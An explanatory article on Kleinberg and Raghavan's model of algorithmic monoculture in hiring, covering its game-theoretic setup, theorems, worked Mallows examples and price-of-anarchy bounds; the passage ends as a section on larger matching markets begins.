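# Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of algorithmic monoculture and social welfare

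## What does the paper ask, and how does its hiring model work?

Algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The opposite, in which each uses its own separate evaluation, is called polyculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled monoculture mathematically, using hiring as their example, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, May 2021). They showed that two firms can each do best by adopting the same hiring algorithm, one more accurate than either firm's own evaluator, and still hire worse people between them than if both had kept their own evaluators.

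### The question

Earlier critics of monoculture mostly worried about two other harms. One is correlated failure, such as when a region that plants a single crop variety can lose its whole harvest to one pathogen. Writers on computer security have long used the same comparison. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale applied it to credit scoring, where lenders' methods had converged and then, in their words, "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed."

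The other harm is to individuals. If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it scores badly may be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil publicized. One employer after another rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan asked whether average hiring quality must rise when every firm adopts the same, more accurate algorithm, assuming that no shock ever arrives and the algorithm works as advertised. They found that it need not. This challenges the view that monoculture is a trade-off between higher average quality in most years and the risk of an occasional disaster and bad luck for particular people. A defender of the shared algorithm therefore cannot assume that better hiring overall makes up for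 the harm to the people it screens out.

### Two firms and one vendor

The model is a very small labour market with n candidates. Candidate i has a true value xᵢ, which is what a firm gains by hiring that person and is the same for every firm. Candidates are numbered from best to worst, so x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ. Values can be negative, since a worker may produce less than they cost in wages.

Two firms have one vacancy each. Neither can observe the true values, so each works from a ranking of the candidates, and each has two possible sources for it:

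- A private evaluator, written H. This is the firm's own ranking, and its errors are independent of the other firm's errors.
- The shared algorithm, written A. A single vendor supplies it, and two firms that both choose it receive the identical ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan call H a "human evaluator," but the mathematics depends on whether firms use separate rankings or a common one, not on whether a human produces them. Hedden and Raghavan, restating the model five years later, describe a choice between a private algorithm and a public one.

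Each firm chooses A or H before it sees any ranking. Chance then decides which firm hires first. That firm takes the candidate at the top of its ranking, and the other firm takes the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available. Candidates accept whatever offer they get. (Economists know this procedure as random serial dictatorship.)

An example with three candidates shows how the choices play out. The names and numbers are invented for illustration. Let Ines be worth 10, Jonas 8 and Kira 3, and suppose the rankings happen to come out like this:

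- Shared algorithm: Ines, Kira, Jonas
- Firm 1's private evaluator: Jonas, Ines, Kira
- Firm 2's private evaluator: Jonas, Kira, Ines

| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | If Firm 1 hires first | If Firm 2 hires first | Average total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Firm 1 gets Ines, Firm 2 gets Kira | Firm 2 gets Ines, Firm 1 gets Kira | 13 |
| A | H | Firm 1 gets Ines, Firm 2 gets Jonas | Firm 2 gets Jonas, Firm 1 gets Ines | 18 |
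| H | A | Firm 1 gets Jonas, Firm 2 gets Ines | Firm 2 gets Ines, Firm 1 gets Jonas | 18 |
| H | H | Firm 1 gets Jonas, Firm 2 gets Kira | Firm 2 gets Jonas, Firm 1 gets Ines | 14.5 |

The shared ranking, A, correctly puts Ines first but wrongly places Kira above Jonas. This mistake doesn't affect whichever firm hires first. When both firms use A, the second firm always hires Kira, because Ines is already taken. When only one firm uses A, the other uses its private ranking and hires Jonas. When both firms use private evaluators, the result depends on the hiring order, because both evaluators rank Jonas first but only Firm 1's ranks Ines second.

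This is a single draw, so it doesn't show which choice is better. If the shared ranking had been Ines, Jonas, Kira, two firms using it would have hired the best possible pair. The firms must choose a source before they know what ranking it will produce, so the sources should be compared by their average results over all the rankings each might produce.

Three is also the smallest number of candidates for which the rankings can affect total welfare. Robert Kleinberg (not Jon), Sinanaj and Tardos point out in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that total welfare depends only on who gets hired, not on which firm hires them, because all firms place the same value on a given candidate. With two candidates and two vacancies, both candidates get hired whatever the rankings are.

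### What counts as a noisy ranking

To average over possible rankings, the model must specify how errors arise. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat an evaluator as a random process that takes the candidates' true values and produces a ranking, with some rankings more likely than others. For example, the process could add a random error to each candidate's true value and then sort the candidates by the results.

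A single number, the accuracy parameter θ, controls how good the process is. Both private evaluators have accuracy θ_H, and the algorithm has accuracy θ_A. The firms know both numbers and the distribution from which the candidates' values are drawn. In the extreme case, they may know the exact values but not which candidate has which value. For example, an employer can be sure that the pool contains one candidate worth 10 without knowing who it is.

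The two sources belong to the same family of random processes and differ only in θ. Kleinberg and Raghavan call such a family a *noisy permutation family* (a permutation is an ordering) if it meets three conditions.

**Differentiability.** The probability of each possible ranking changes smoothly as θ changes. A tiny improvement in accuracy never makes the evaluator's behaviour jump.

**Asymptotic optimality** means that the probability of getting exactly the true ranking approaches 1 as θ grows without limit.

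**Monotonicity.** Raising θ increases the expected value of the top-ranked candidate. If any fixed set of candidates is removed from the finished ranking, raising θ never lowers the expected value of the highest-ranked candidate who remains.

Candidates are crossed off after the ranking is made, which matches what the second firm does in the model. When its rival hires someone, it deletes that name and takes the next one on its list, without re-evaluating the remaining candidates. But monotonicity applies to deletions unrelated to the ranking's own errors. When both firms use the shared algorithm, the deleted name is always that ranking's first choice, so monotonicity gives no guarantee about who comes next.

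These requirements are weak. They define "more accurate" without assuming a particular theory of how evaluators make mistakes, and several standard statistical models of ranking satisfy them.

### The game between the firms

A firm's utility is the value of the person it hires, and it chooses between A and H to maximize its expected utility. The expected utility of either choice can depend on the other firm's choice, so this is a problem in game theory.

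A strategy is *strictly dominant* if it gives a player a strictly better result than any alternative, whatever the other players do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a version from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. For A to be strictly dominant in the hiring model, a firm must expect a better hire from A than from H both when its rival uses H and when its rival uses A.

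An *equilibrium* is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If A is strictly dominant for both firms, the only equilibrium is for both to use A.

Kleinberg and Raghavan judge an equilibrium by its *social welfare*, which they define as the sum of the two firms' expected utilities. This equals the expected total value of the people hired and leaves out whatever the applicants themselves gain or lose. The two firms have equally accurate private evaluators and an equal chance of hiring first, so when both make the same choice, each expects half the total. If social welfare is lower when both use A than when both use H, each firm's expected utility is therefore lower too.

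Kleinberg and Raghavan describe their result as a form of *Braess's paradox*, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who found in 1968 that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down. In a common textbook case, 4,000 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes 45 minutes and another that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an almost instantaneous link is built that lets drivers use both variable stretches and skip the 45-minute ones. Each driver gains by switching to the new path, until all 4,000 are on it and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No one switches back, because a driver who did so alone would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

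In the hiring model, the algorithm is like the new road in Braess's paradox. Before a vendor offers it, both firms have only their private evaluators to use. Once it is available, each firm switches to it out of self-interest, and both can end up worse off than before.

### The main theorem

Theorem 1 gives conditions under which this happens. It adds two conditions to the three requirements on rankings. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any private accuracy θ_H there is some higher algorithmic accuracy θ_A at which using A is strictly dominant for both firms, but social welfare would be higher if both used H.

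Theorem 1 implies that sharing a better algorithm makes hiring worse only at some levels of accuracy. If the algorithm is accurate enough, two firms using it will almost always hire the two best candidates, and private evaluators that make mistakes cannot beat that. If the algorithm is only slightly better than the private evaluators, A is not dominant under the theorem's conditions, and a firm whose rival uses A does better to stay with H. The harmful accuracies lie between these extremes. They form a range because the probabilities vary smoothly and both comparisons are strict, so accuracies close enough to a harmful one are harmful too. Theorem 1 does not give the width of this range or the size of the loss within it.

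### What the model leaves out

Kleinberg and Raghavan call their model stylized, and probably its most important simplification is that the private evaluators are independent of one another. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible for both people and software. Hiring managers tend to overrate physically attractive candidates and underrate those who speak with a non-native accent, so two managers at different firms will often make the same mistake. Separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data and evaluate the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles. The more the private evaluators' errors coincide, the less firms lose by giving up those evaluators, so a model that assumes full independence makes polyculture look better than it is.

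The model also assumes a single correct ranking of candidates, which Hedden and Raghavan call an idealization. Real employers want different things, so a candidate who is second-best for one firm may be the best available for another.

Applicants in the model have no preferences between employers, and their welfare is not counted in the total social welfare. Exactly two of them get jobs whichever rankings the firms use, so in the model monoculture can change who is out of work but not how many people are. Wages are a fixed cost already subtracted from a candidate's value, and there is no bargaining. Hedden and Raghavan note that in a market where firms make offers simultaneously, a shared algorithm would lead several firms to make offers to the same few people, who might then push up their pay. This cannot happen in the 2021 model because nobody ever holds two offers.

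The model also leaves out interviews. In practice, many firms use an algorithm to narrow down applications and leave the final choice to a recruiter, who may catch some of its errors. In the model, a firm must hire the highest-ranked candidate left on its list, even if seeing whom its rival hired gives it reason to reconsider. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos also study a version in which the firm can pick anyone, and find that under minimal assumptions it has no need to choose differently. The model also ignores the cost of both sources of rankings, although saving money on evaluation is an obvious reason for a firm to buy an algorithm.

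Finally, the model has only one vendor. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggested that if several algorithms were on sale, firms might cluster around different ones, weighing accuracy against the drawback of sharing a ranking with competitors. They left that case open, and Kleinberg and colleagues took it up in 2026, allowing any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources.

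## Why can a more accurate shared algorithm lead to worse hiring?

When two firms share a ranking, one hires the top candidate and the other hires the second. Together they act like a single employer filling two vacancies from one list, so the quality of their hiring depends on whether that list is a good way to fill the second vacancy.

### Should a committee rank the candidates again?

Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a hiring committee with two jobs to fill. The committee meets, ranks all the candidates and hires the one at the top. For the second job, it can either hire the runner-up or meet again the next day, form a new ranking independent of the first, and hire the highest-ranked candidate who remains. Under several standard models of error, meeting again helps, even though the committee is no better at judging people on the second day.

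Suppose the committee's score for each candidate is their true value plus a random error. If the winner scores 7, the other candidates all scored below 7. That is to be expected of a weak candidate, but a strong one may have needed bad luck to score so low. So among the people left on the first day's list, the better ones have probably had worse luck than the others, and the list is less likely to rank them correctly. A new ranking doesn't have this problem, because its errors don't depend on who won the first one.

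Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for three candidates when the errors follow either a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. The old list is less informative about the other two candidates when the winner's score is lower. With Laplace errors, if the winner's score is below the true values of both remaining candidates, their order on the old list is equally likely to be right or wrong.

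### Preference for the first position

The first condition of Theorem 1 makes the committee's choice precise. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy. Write π₁ for the value of the candidate π ranks first and π₂ for the value of the one it ranks second, and likewise for σ. Rankings show a *preference for the first position* if

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

The condition is that when the two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on the same list. This would be a very mild requirement without the disagreement, since any sensible ranking has a better first choice than second. Disagreement makes it more demanding, because at least one ranking must then be wrong about who is best, which is a reason to trust both less.

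This is equivalent to saying that the second firm to hire should use an independent ranking instead of its rival's if the two are equally accurate. Let U_AA be the expected value of the second firm's hire when both firms use the shared algorithm, and U_AH the same quantity when the first firm uses the algorithm and the second uses its private evaluator. Let σ be the algorithm's ranking and π the private one.

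If the second firm uses σ, it gets σ₂, because its rival has already taken σ₁. If it uses π, it gets π₁ when π₁ and σ₁ are different candidates and π₂ when they are the same. The gain from using π instead of σ is π₁ − σ₂ in the first case and π₂ − σ₂ in the second.

The two rankings come from the same random process, and "their first choices differ" is a symmetrical statement about them. Whether or not the first choices differ, then, π₂ and σ₂ have the same average. The gain when they match averages out to zero, and in the other case π₂ can replace σ₂. This leaves

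U_AH − U_AA = Pr[π₁ ≠ σ₁] × E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁].

The left side is positive exactly when the condition holds.

Hedden and Raghavan give a more general intuition that independent decision-makers can use more information than a centralized one. Two firms with private evaluators have two assessments of the pool between them, instead of the one they would have if they shared an algorithm. This is a good guide to the result but doesn't prove it, because each firm uses only its own ranking and nobody combines them. Some kinds of error violate the condition even when the rankings are independent.

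### Preference for weaker competition

The other condition concerns the candidates the first firm leaves for the second. Rankings show a *preference for weaker competition* if a second firm using its private evaluator has a better expected hire when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. If the algorithm is more accurate than the private evaluators, this means U_AH < U_HH, where U_HH is the expected value of the second hire when both firms use private evaluators.

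A more accurate rival is more likely to take the best candidate, which tends to hurt the second firm. But the second firm's result also depends on how easily its evaluator can tell the remaining candidates apart, and a more accurate rival could, in principle, take someone whose absence makes this easier. The condition that a more accurate rival leaves the second firm worse off is therefore an assumption that has to be checked for each model of error.

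A firm that adopts the algorithm also hurts a rival that doesn't. The rival evaluates candidates just as accurately as before, but it chooses from a worse pool whenever it hires second.

### The proof

Let U_A and U_H be the expected value of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm or its private evaluator. Each firm goes first half the time, so a choice is worth the average of what it brings when hiring first and when hiring second. The algorithm is strictly dominant if both of these hold:

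- Against a rival using H: U_A + U_HA > U_H + U_HH
- Against a rival using A: U_A + U_AA > U_H + U_AH

(The first letter after U is always the source used by the firm that hires first. Both sides leave out the factor of one half.)

Now fix the private evaluators' accuracy, θ_H, and let the algorithm's accuracy, θ_A, rise from that level.

1. **Against a rival using H, the algorithm is always better.** Monotonicity guarantees a better first choice, so U_A > U_H. If the firm hires second, its rival has removed someone using an independent ranking. Whoever that was, monotonicity says that the more accurate ranking does at least as well with the people left, so U_HA ≥ U_HH.

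2. **Against a rival using A, the private evaluator is better when the two are equally accurate.** At θ_A = θ_H the first hire is equally good from either source, so only the second hire matters. Preference for the first position gives U_AH > U_AA. Monotonicity, as noted earlier, gives no guarantee in this case.

3. **Against a rival using A, a nearly perfect algorithm is better.** Once θ_A is high enough, two firms sharing the algorithm almost always hire the best two candidates, while a private evaluator of fixed accuracy still makes mistakes.

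4. **Somewhere in between, a firm whose rival uses A is indifferent.** All these expected values change continuously with θ_A, so the advantage cannot pass from H to A without being zero at some point. If that happens more than once, take the last such point and call it θ*. There, U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.

5. **At θ*, total welfare is higher with private evaluators.** Welfare when both firms use the algorithm is U_A + U_AA, which at this point equals U_H + U_AH. Preference for weaker competition says that U_AH < U_HH, so this is less than U_H + U_HH, the welfare when both use private evaluators.

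6. **A slightly better algorithm makes the preference strict.** Just above θ*, using the algorithm is strictly better against either choice by the rival. The welfare gap at θ* was also strict, so a small enough increase in accuracy cannot close it. This completes the proof.

The paradox arises in the fifth step. At θ*, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own private evaluator. Either way, it does worse than before the algorithm existed, when its rival's ranking was noisier. Neither firm can restore that earlier situation alone, because giving up the algorithm doesn't make its rival give it up.

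### A worked example

To put numbers on this, the model needs a specific kind of error. A convenient choice is the *Mallows model*, introduced by the statistician Colin Mallows in 1957. It gives a ranking π the probability

Pr[π] ∝ φ^(−d),

where d is the number of pairs of candidates that π puts in the wrong order and φ > 1 measures accuracy. Each extra wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by φ. If φ = 2, for example, a ranking with one wrong pair is half as likely as the true order, and one with two wrong pairs is a quarter as likely. (Kleinberg and colleagues write the same model with φ between 0 and 1, so for them a smaller number means a more accurate ranking.)

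The numbers that follow are a new calculation for illustration and do not come from Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper. Let Ines now be worth 2, Jonas 1 and Kira 0. The private evaluators have accuracy φ_H = 2 and the shared algorithm is a little better, at φ_A = 2.15. These are one firm's expected results:

| The firm uses | Its rival uses | Value of its hire if it goes first | Value of its hire if it goes second | Expected utility |
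|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.466 | 1.000 | 1.233 |
| H | A | 1.429 | 1.032 | 1.230 |
| A | H | 1.466 | 1.078 | 1.272 |
| H | H | 1.429 | 1.054 | 1.241 |

Using the algorithm is a strictly dominant strategy for each firm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets 1.233 by using it too and 1.230 by using its private evaluator. If its rival uses a private evaluator, the firm gets 1.272 with the algorithm and 1.241 with its own evaluator. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and get 1.233 each, about 0.7% less than the 1.241 they would each have got with their private evaluators.

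Compared with using two private evaluators, sharing the algorithm raises the expected value of the first hire from 1.429 to 1.466 but lowers that of the second from 1.054 to 1.000. The second hire's expected value would be exactly 1 at any accuracy. Because the three values are evenly spaced, the algorithm is as likely to move Ines down to second place as to move Kira up to it, and the two mistakes cancel out on average. Making the shared algorithm more accurate therefore improves only the first hire in this example.

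The private evaluator does better as a second opinion because it is more likely to pick the better remaining candidate when Jonas, the middle candidate, is hired first. The algorithm ranks Jonas first about 28% of the time, and the second firm must then choose between Ines and Kira. The algorithm's list puts Ines ahead in 68% of these cases, while the less accurate private evaluator puts her ahead in 76%. A complete ranking that places Kira above Ines must also misplace Jonas relative to at least one of them, so the mistake involves at least two wrong pairs and is rare. Once Jonas is at the top, swapping the other two adds only one wrong pair, so the mistake is more common. When Ines or Kira is hired first, the algorithm orders the remaining two slightly better than the private evaluator (68% against 67%), but this advantage is too small to make up the difference.

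### Why the firms don't stop

In the example, the paradox depends on the firms choosing a source before they know who will hire first. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm that switches to it gains 0.037 when it hires first and loses 0.032 when it hires second. The two orders are equally likely, so switching is slightly better on average. If the firms knew the order in advance, the first would use the algorithm and the second would keep its private evaluator. Their hires would then be worth 2.498 in total, more than the 2.483 from two private evaluators.

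Most of the harm from adopting the algorithm also falls on the other firm. The first firm to adopt it gains 0.031 and lowers its rival's payoff by 0.011, so total welfare rises. When the rival adopts it too, the rival gains less than 0.003 and lowers the first firm's payoff by 0.039, so total welfare falls. The payoffs rank in the same order as those of the prisoner's dilemma, a parallel that Hedden and Raghavan also draw. Unlike in the standard version, however, the two firms' combined payoff is highest, at 2.503, when exactly one of them uses the algorithm.

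The harmful range in this example is narrow. With φ_H = 2:

- If φ_A is between 2 and about 2.14, the algorithm isn't dominant. Kleinberg and Raghavan find two kinds of equilibrium in this situation: either one firm uses the algorithm and the other its private evaluator, or both choose at random with some fixed probability.
- Between about 2.14 and 2.22, both firms adopt the algorithm and hire worse people than they would with private evaluators.
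- Above about 2.22, both adopt it and hire better people than before.

Even in the last case, when φ_A is below about 2.52, the firms would hire better people in total if one of them kept its private evaluator.

The result in this example depends on the private evaluators being independent. Their independence improves the second hire by 0.054 compared with two firms relying on a single ranking, while the algorithm's greater accuracy improves the first hire by 0.037. If common biases removed a little under a third of the gain from independence, the two gains would be equal and sharing this algorithm would no longer make hiring worse. If the private evaluators always made identical mistakes, the firms would already have a monoculture with a less accurate ranking, so adopting the algorithm would improve hiring.

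## For which kinds of error does the loss occur, and how large can it be?

Theorem 1 applies only if rankings show a preference for the first position and a preference for weaker competition. Whether they do depends on what kind of mistakes evaluators make. Kleinberg and Raghavan checked several standard models of error:

| Kind of error | Number of candidates | Do both conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|
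| Mallows model | Three or more | Yes, whatever the candidates are worth |
| Normal errors in scores | Three | Yes, whatever the candidates are worth |
| Normal errors in scores | Four or more | Unproven |
| Laplace errors in scores | Three | Yes, whatever the candidates are worth |
| Laplace errors in scores | 15 | Not always |
| Gumbel errors in scores (Plackett–Luce model) | Any number | Never |

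### Errors that ignore the size of the gap

The Mallows model gives the most general result. Theorem 3 states that it meets both conditions for any set of candidate values.

The proof of preference for the first position compares candidates two at a time. A Mallows ranking is φ times as likely to place a given pair first and second in the right order as in the wrong order. The condition covers only cases where an independent ranking has a different first choice. This restriction lowers the ratio, because the better candidate is more often the other ranking's first choice too. It lowers the ratio by a factor of at most φ, and reaches that limit only for the best and worst candidates in the pool, so the right order remains more likely for every other pair.

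Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution about this theorem, because errors in the Mallows model don't depend on how far apart the candidates' values are. A Mallows evaluator confuses the best two candidates equally often whether they are worth 10 and 9.9 or 10 and 1. Real evaluators presumably find the second pair easier. The loss in the model also has no upper limit in absolute terms, because if every candidate's value were a thousand times larger, the evaluators would make the same mistakes and the loss would be a thousand times larger.

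### Errors in the candidates' scores

Random utility models, which date back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927, rank candidates by true value plus a random error, so they are less likely to misorder two candidates whose true values are far apart. The errors have a standard deviation of 1/θ, so they shrink as the accuracy parameter θ grows.

Theorem 2 states that both conditions hold with normal or Laplace errors if there are three candidates. Preference for the first position follows from the hiring committee argument, in which the old list becomes less reliable once its top candidate is gone. To prove preference for weaker competition, Kleinberg and Raghavan compare a ranking with the one produced by shrinking all its errors in the same proportion. Shrinking can correct a wrongly ordered pair but never reverse a correct one, so a more accurate rival is no more likely to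 hire the worst candidate. They also show that the best candidate's chance of coming first rises at least as much as anyone else's. The second firm therefore chooses from a worse pool on average.

The proof doesn't extend to larger pools. With three candidates, the second firm chooses between two people, so only a list's reliability in ordering that pair matters. With 15, it chooses among 14, and how reliably the list orders each pair no longer determines how good its top remaining candidate is. In a computation with 15 candidates, Laplace errors and uniformly distributed values, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

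### Why independence can be worth nothing

With errors from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but has a longer tail on the right, the second firm gains exactly nothing from an independent ranking. These errors produce the Plackett–Luce model, which is equivalent to filling the ranking from the top by random draws. Each candidate has a weight of exp(θxᵢ), so better candidates have larger weights. Each draw picks the next candidate in the ranking from those who remain, with chances proportional to their weights.

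Suppose Ines, Jonas and Kira have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the first firm hires Jonas. The second name on its list came from a draw between Ines and Kira, so it is Ines with probability 4/5.

Now suppose the second firm uses a new ranking and crosses off Jonas. Ines is the highest remaining name if she came first, which has probability 4/7, or if she came second behind Jonas, which has probability 2/7 × 4/5 = 8/35. These add up to 4/5, the same as before.

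The same thing happens whoever the first firm hires and however many candidates there are. A firm should therefore use the most accurate ranking available, whatever its rival uses, and the paradox disappears. This is true of any random utility model in which independence has no value at the private evaluators' level of accuracy. Two firms sharing an algorithm as accurate as the private evaluators would then hire at least as well as two firms using those evaluators, and shrinking the algorithm's errors can't make the top two candidates it ranks worse.

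It would be hard to guess which case an employer is in from the shape of the errors alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest simulation, because anyone who can sample candidate values and errors can estimate whether the conditions hold.

### When the old list is better

Even with three candidates, some kinds of error make an independent ranking worse than a shared one. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's counterexamples, the candidates, again named Ines, Jonas and Kira, are worth 1.75, 0.5 and 0. An evaluator scores each of them correctly 90% of the time. Otherwise the score is one point too high or too low, with equal probability.

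Ines is so far ahead that she loses first place only if her score is too low and someone else's is too high. If she does come first, it is therefore slightly less likely that Jonas or Kira got too high a score. This affects Kira more than Jonas, because he usually beats her without an inflated score, while an inflated score is one of the main ways she can overtake him. A ranking with Ines first therefore orders the other two correctly slightly more often than a new ranking does, 90.94% of the time against 90.75%.

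Averaged over everyone the first firm might hire, the second firm loses about 0.00076 by using an independent ranking. The effect is tiny, but its sign is the opposite of what Theorem 1 requires. Errors that take only three values don't meet the model's smoothness requirement, but Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a smooth distribution with three very narrow peaks gives the same result.

Another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's counterexamples violates preference for weaker competition. In it, a more accurate rival hires the middle candidate more often and the worst one less often. This helps the second firm, because the best candidate is much easier to tell apart from the worst than from the middle one.

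### How large are the losses in the examples?

Kleinberg and Raghavan report the size of the loss in two cases. In the first, there are two firms, normal errors and three candidates whose values come from a uniform distribution centred on zero. At some accuracies, both firms use the algorithm and total welfare is about 4% lower than with private evaluators. In the second, there are three firms, four candidates with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and Mallows errors with φ_A = 2 and φ_H = 1.75. Each firm gets about 0.551 when all three use the algorithm, compared with about 0.552 if all three used private evaluators, a loss of about 0.2%.

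These percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on where the scale of candidate values has its zero. Adding 10 to every candidate's value would change no one's choices but would make any percentage loss much smaller. A fairer measure is the loss as a share of the firms' gain over hiring at random. In the 4% example, random hiring is worth zero on average, so the firms lose 4% of that gain. In the three-firm example, random hiring is worth 0.5, so the loss is about 2% of the gain. By the same measure, the 0.7% loss in the earlier worked example is about 3.5%.

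All these examples were built to show that the paradox exists, and Kleinberg and Raghavan don't present either of theirs as the largest possible loss. They point out that small losses could persist unnoticed, because no sudden failure would draw attention to them.

If some candidates are worth less than their wages, even a small loss can turn a profit into a deficit. In the worked example, the two firms' hires are worth 2.483 in total with private evaluators and 2.466 with the shared algorithm. Subtracting 1.24 from each candidate's value changes no one's choices, but the totals become 0.003 and −0.014. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention this possibility as a reason why a ratio between the best outcome and the equilibrium is not always meaningful in their model.

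### More than two firms

The three-firm example shows that the paradox can occur with more than two firms. To study larger groups, Kleinberg and Raghavan used a version with Mallows errors in which the hiring order is fixed and known, and each firm picks its best source given what earlier firms use.

By Theorem 4, it is optimal for every firm to use its own evaluator when private evaluators are at least as accurate as the algorithm. If no earlier firm has used the algorithm, the algorithm provides just another independent ranking, no better than the one the firm already has.

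When the algorithm is more accurate, the first firm always uses it, but the others follow no simple pattern. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed the best choices for five firms and six candidates with uniformly distributed values. The other four firms can choose between the algorithm and private evaluators in 16 ways, and each is optimal at some combination of accuracies. Only the first firm uses the algorithm if it is slightly better, and all five use it if it is much better. In between, firms may alternate, with the first, third and fifth using the algorithm and the second and fourth using private evaluators.

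Kleinberg and Raghavan left two extensions of their theorems open. One is to prove that the paradox occurs for more than two firms at every level of private accuracy and for any candidate values, as it does for two firms in the Mallows model. The other is to extend Theorem 2 to normal errors with more than three candidates. Neither appears to have been settled. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos restated the theorems in 2026 with the same limits as in 2021. Their paper answers a different open question, how large the loss can be.

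### An upper limit on the loss

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure how large the loss can be with the *price of anarchy*, which is the highest social welfare that any choice of sources could achieve, divided by social welfare at the worst equilibrium. They prove that it is at most 2 if no candidate has a negative value and all the rankings are *stochastically consistent*. Under these conditions, firms that choose their sources selfishly get at least half the total value they could have got by coordinating. The bound holds for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources, including sources of different quality.

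A ranking method is stochastically consistent if swapping two correctly ordered candidates never produces a more likely ranking. Formally, let candidate k be worth at least as much as candidate ℓ, and let position i be above position j. Then, wherever the other candidates are placed,

Pr[k in position i, ℓ in position j | the other positions] ≥ Pr[ℓ in position i, k in position j | the other positions].

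For example, the ranking Ines, Kira, Jonas must be at least as likely as Jonas, Kira, Ines, because Ines is worth more than Jonas.

The Mallows model meets this requirement because the swap always adds at least one wrong pair. Random utility models with independent errors from a normal, Laplace or Gumbel distribution also meet it. The bound therefore applies whether or not the conditions of Theorem 1 hold.

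The proof compares an equilibrium with the best possible choice of sources, holding the hiring order fixed. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, the person it would hire under the best choice either has already been hired by an earlier firm or is still available. This splits the value of the best outcome into two parts, one of which must be at least half the total.

- **If at least half the value is in people already hired by earlier firms**, those people are part of the equilibrium outcome too. No other hire has a negative value, so the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best outcome.
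- **If at least half the value is in people still available**, imagine that one firm switches to the source it would use under the best choice. Whenever its hire from the best outcome is available, the firm gets either that person or someone its new ranking places higher. Stochastic consistency ensures that this is at least as good on average. In an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so each must already be getting at least this much. Adding up the firms again gives at least half the best outcome.

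The argument depends on every candidate having a non-negative value. Otherwise, bad hires elsewhere in the equilibrium could cancel out the value of the good ones. Two of the three candidates have negative values in the example where a profit becomes a deficit, so that example doesn't conflict with the bound. Positive totals aren't enough for the bound to hold. If you subtract 1.233 from each value in the worked example instead of 1.24, both totals stay above zero, but the total with private evaluators is more than 200 times the other.

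### How close can the loss come to half?

Robert Kleinberg and colleagues show that no smaller bound would work for every number of firms, but their example is quite different from the 2021 model. It has two shared algorithms and no private evaluators. Among 2ⁿ candidates for n jobs, one is worth 1, another is worth slightly less, and the rest are worth nothing. Algorithm A always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Algorithm A′ puts the two valuable candidates in random positions among the first n.

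If every firm uses A′, the firms hire the top n candidates on the A′ list, including both valuable ones, for a total value of nearly 2. If every firm uses A, they hire the best candidate but almost certainly miss the other valuable one, for a total of about 1. Yet no firm wants to switch to A′ while the others keep using A. With A, a firm has a 1/n chance of going first and getting the best candidate. If it switched, it would have roughly the same chance of getting a valuable candidate, but usually the slightly less valuable one.

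The firms in this example lose value because they share the wrong algorithm, not because they give up independent judgment. The example therefore doesn't show that moving from private evaluators to a single shared algorithm can reduce total value by anything close to half. The largest possible loss from that move remains unclear. Hedden and Raghavan take the bound to mean that monoculture does only modest harm when firms are free to opt out, and they expect much smaller losses outside pathological cases. The numerical examples support this view better than the bound does, since losing half the value of all hires would not be modest.

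Without stochastic consistency, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case, which they call unrealistic, where the shared algorithm always ranks one valuable candidate first, followed by worthless ones. The private evaluators rank a group of useful candidates from worst to best, with the most valuable person in the pool last in that group. The firms therefore hire that person only if they all use private evaluators. But using the algorithm is a dominant strategy, so no firm uses a private evaluator.

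The possible loss is smaller when departures from consistency are milder. If the right order of two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong order, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². This bound is 2 when δ = 0, about 2.23 when δ = 0.1 and 5 when δ = 0.5. It is relevant to biased evaluators, which may systematically rank a weaker candidate above a stronger one because of a characteristic unrelated to ability.

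## What have larger market models and real screening data shown?

### Many firms and many applicants

The two-firm examples show losses of a few percent at most, but the gap between shared and separate evaluation can be much larger when many firms hire at once. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a market with a very large pool of applicants, too few jobs, and m firms with equal numbers of vacancies. As before, firms see only a score, the applicant's true value plus a random error. Each applicant's error is the same at every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture.

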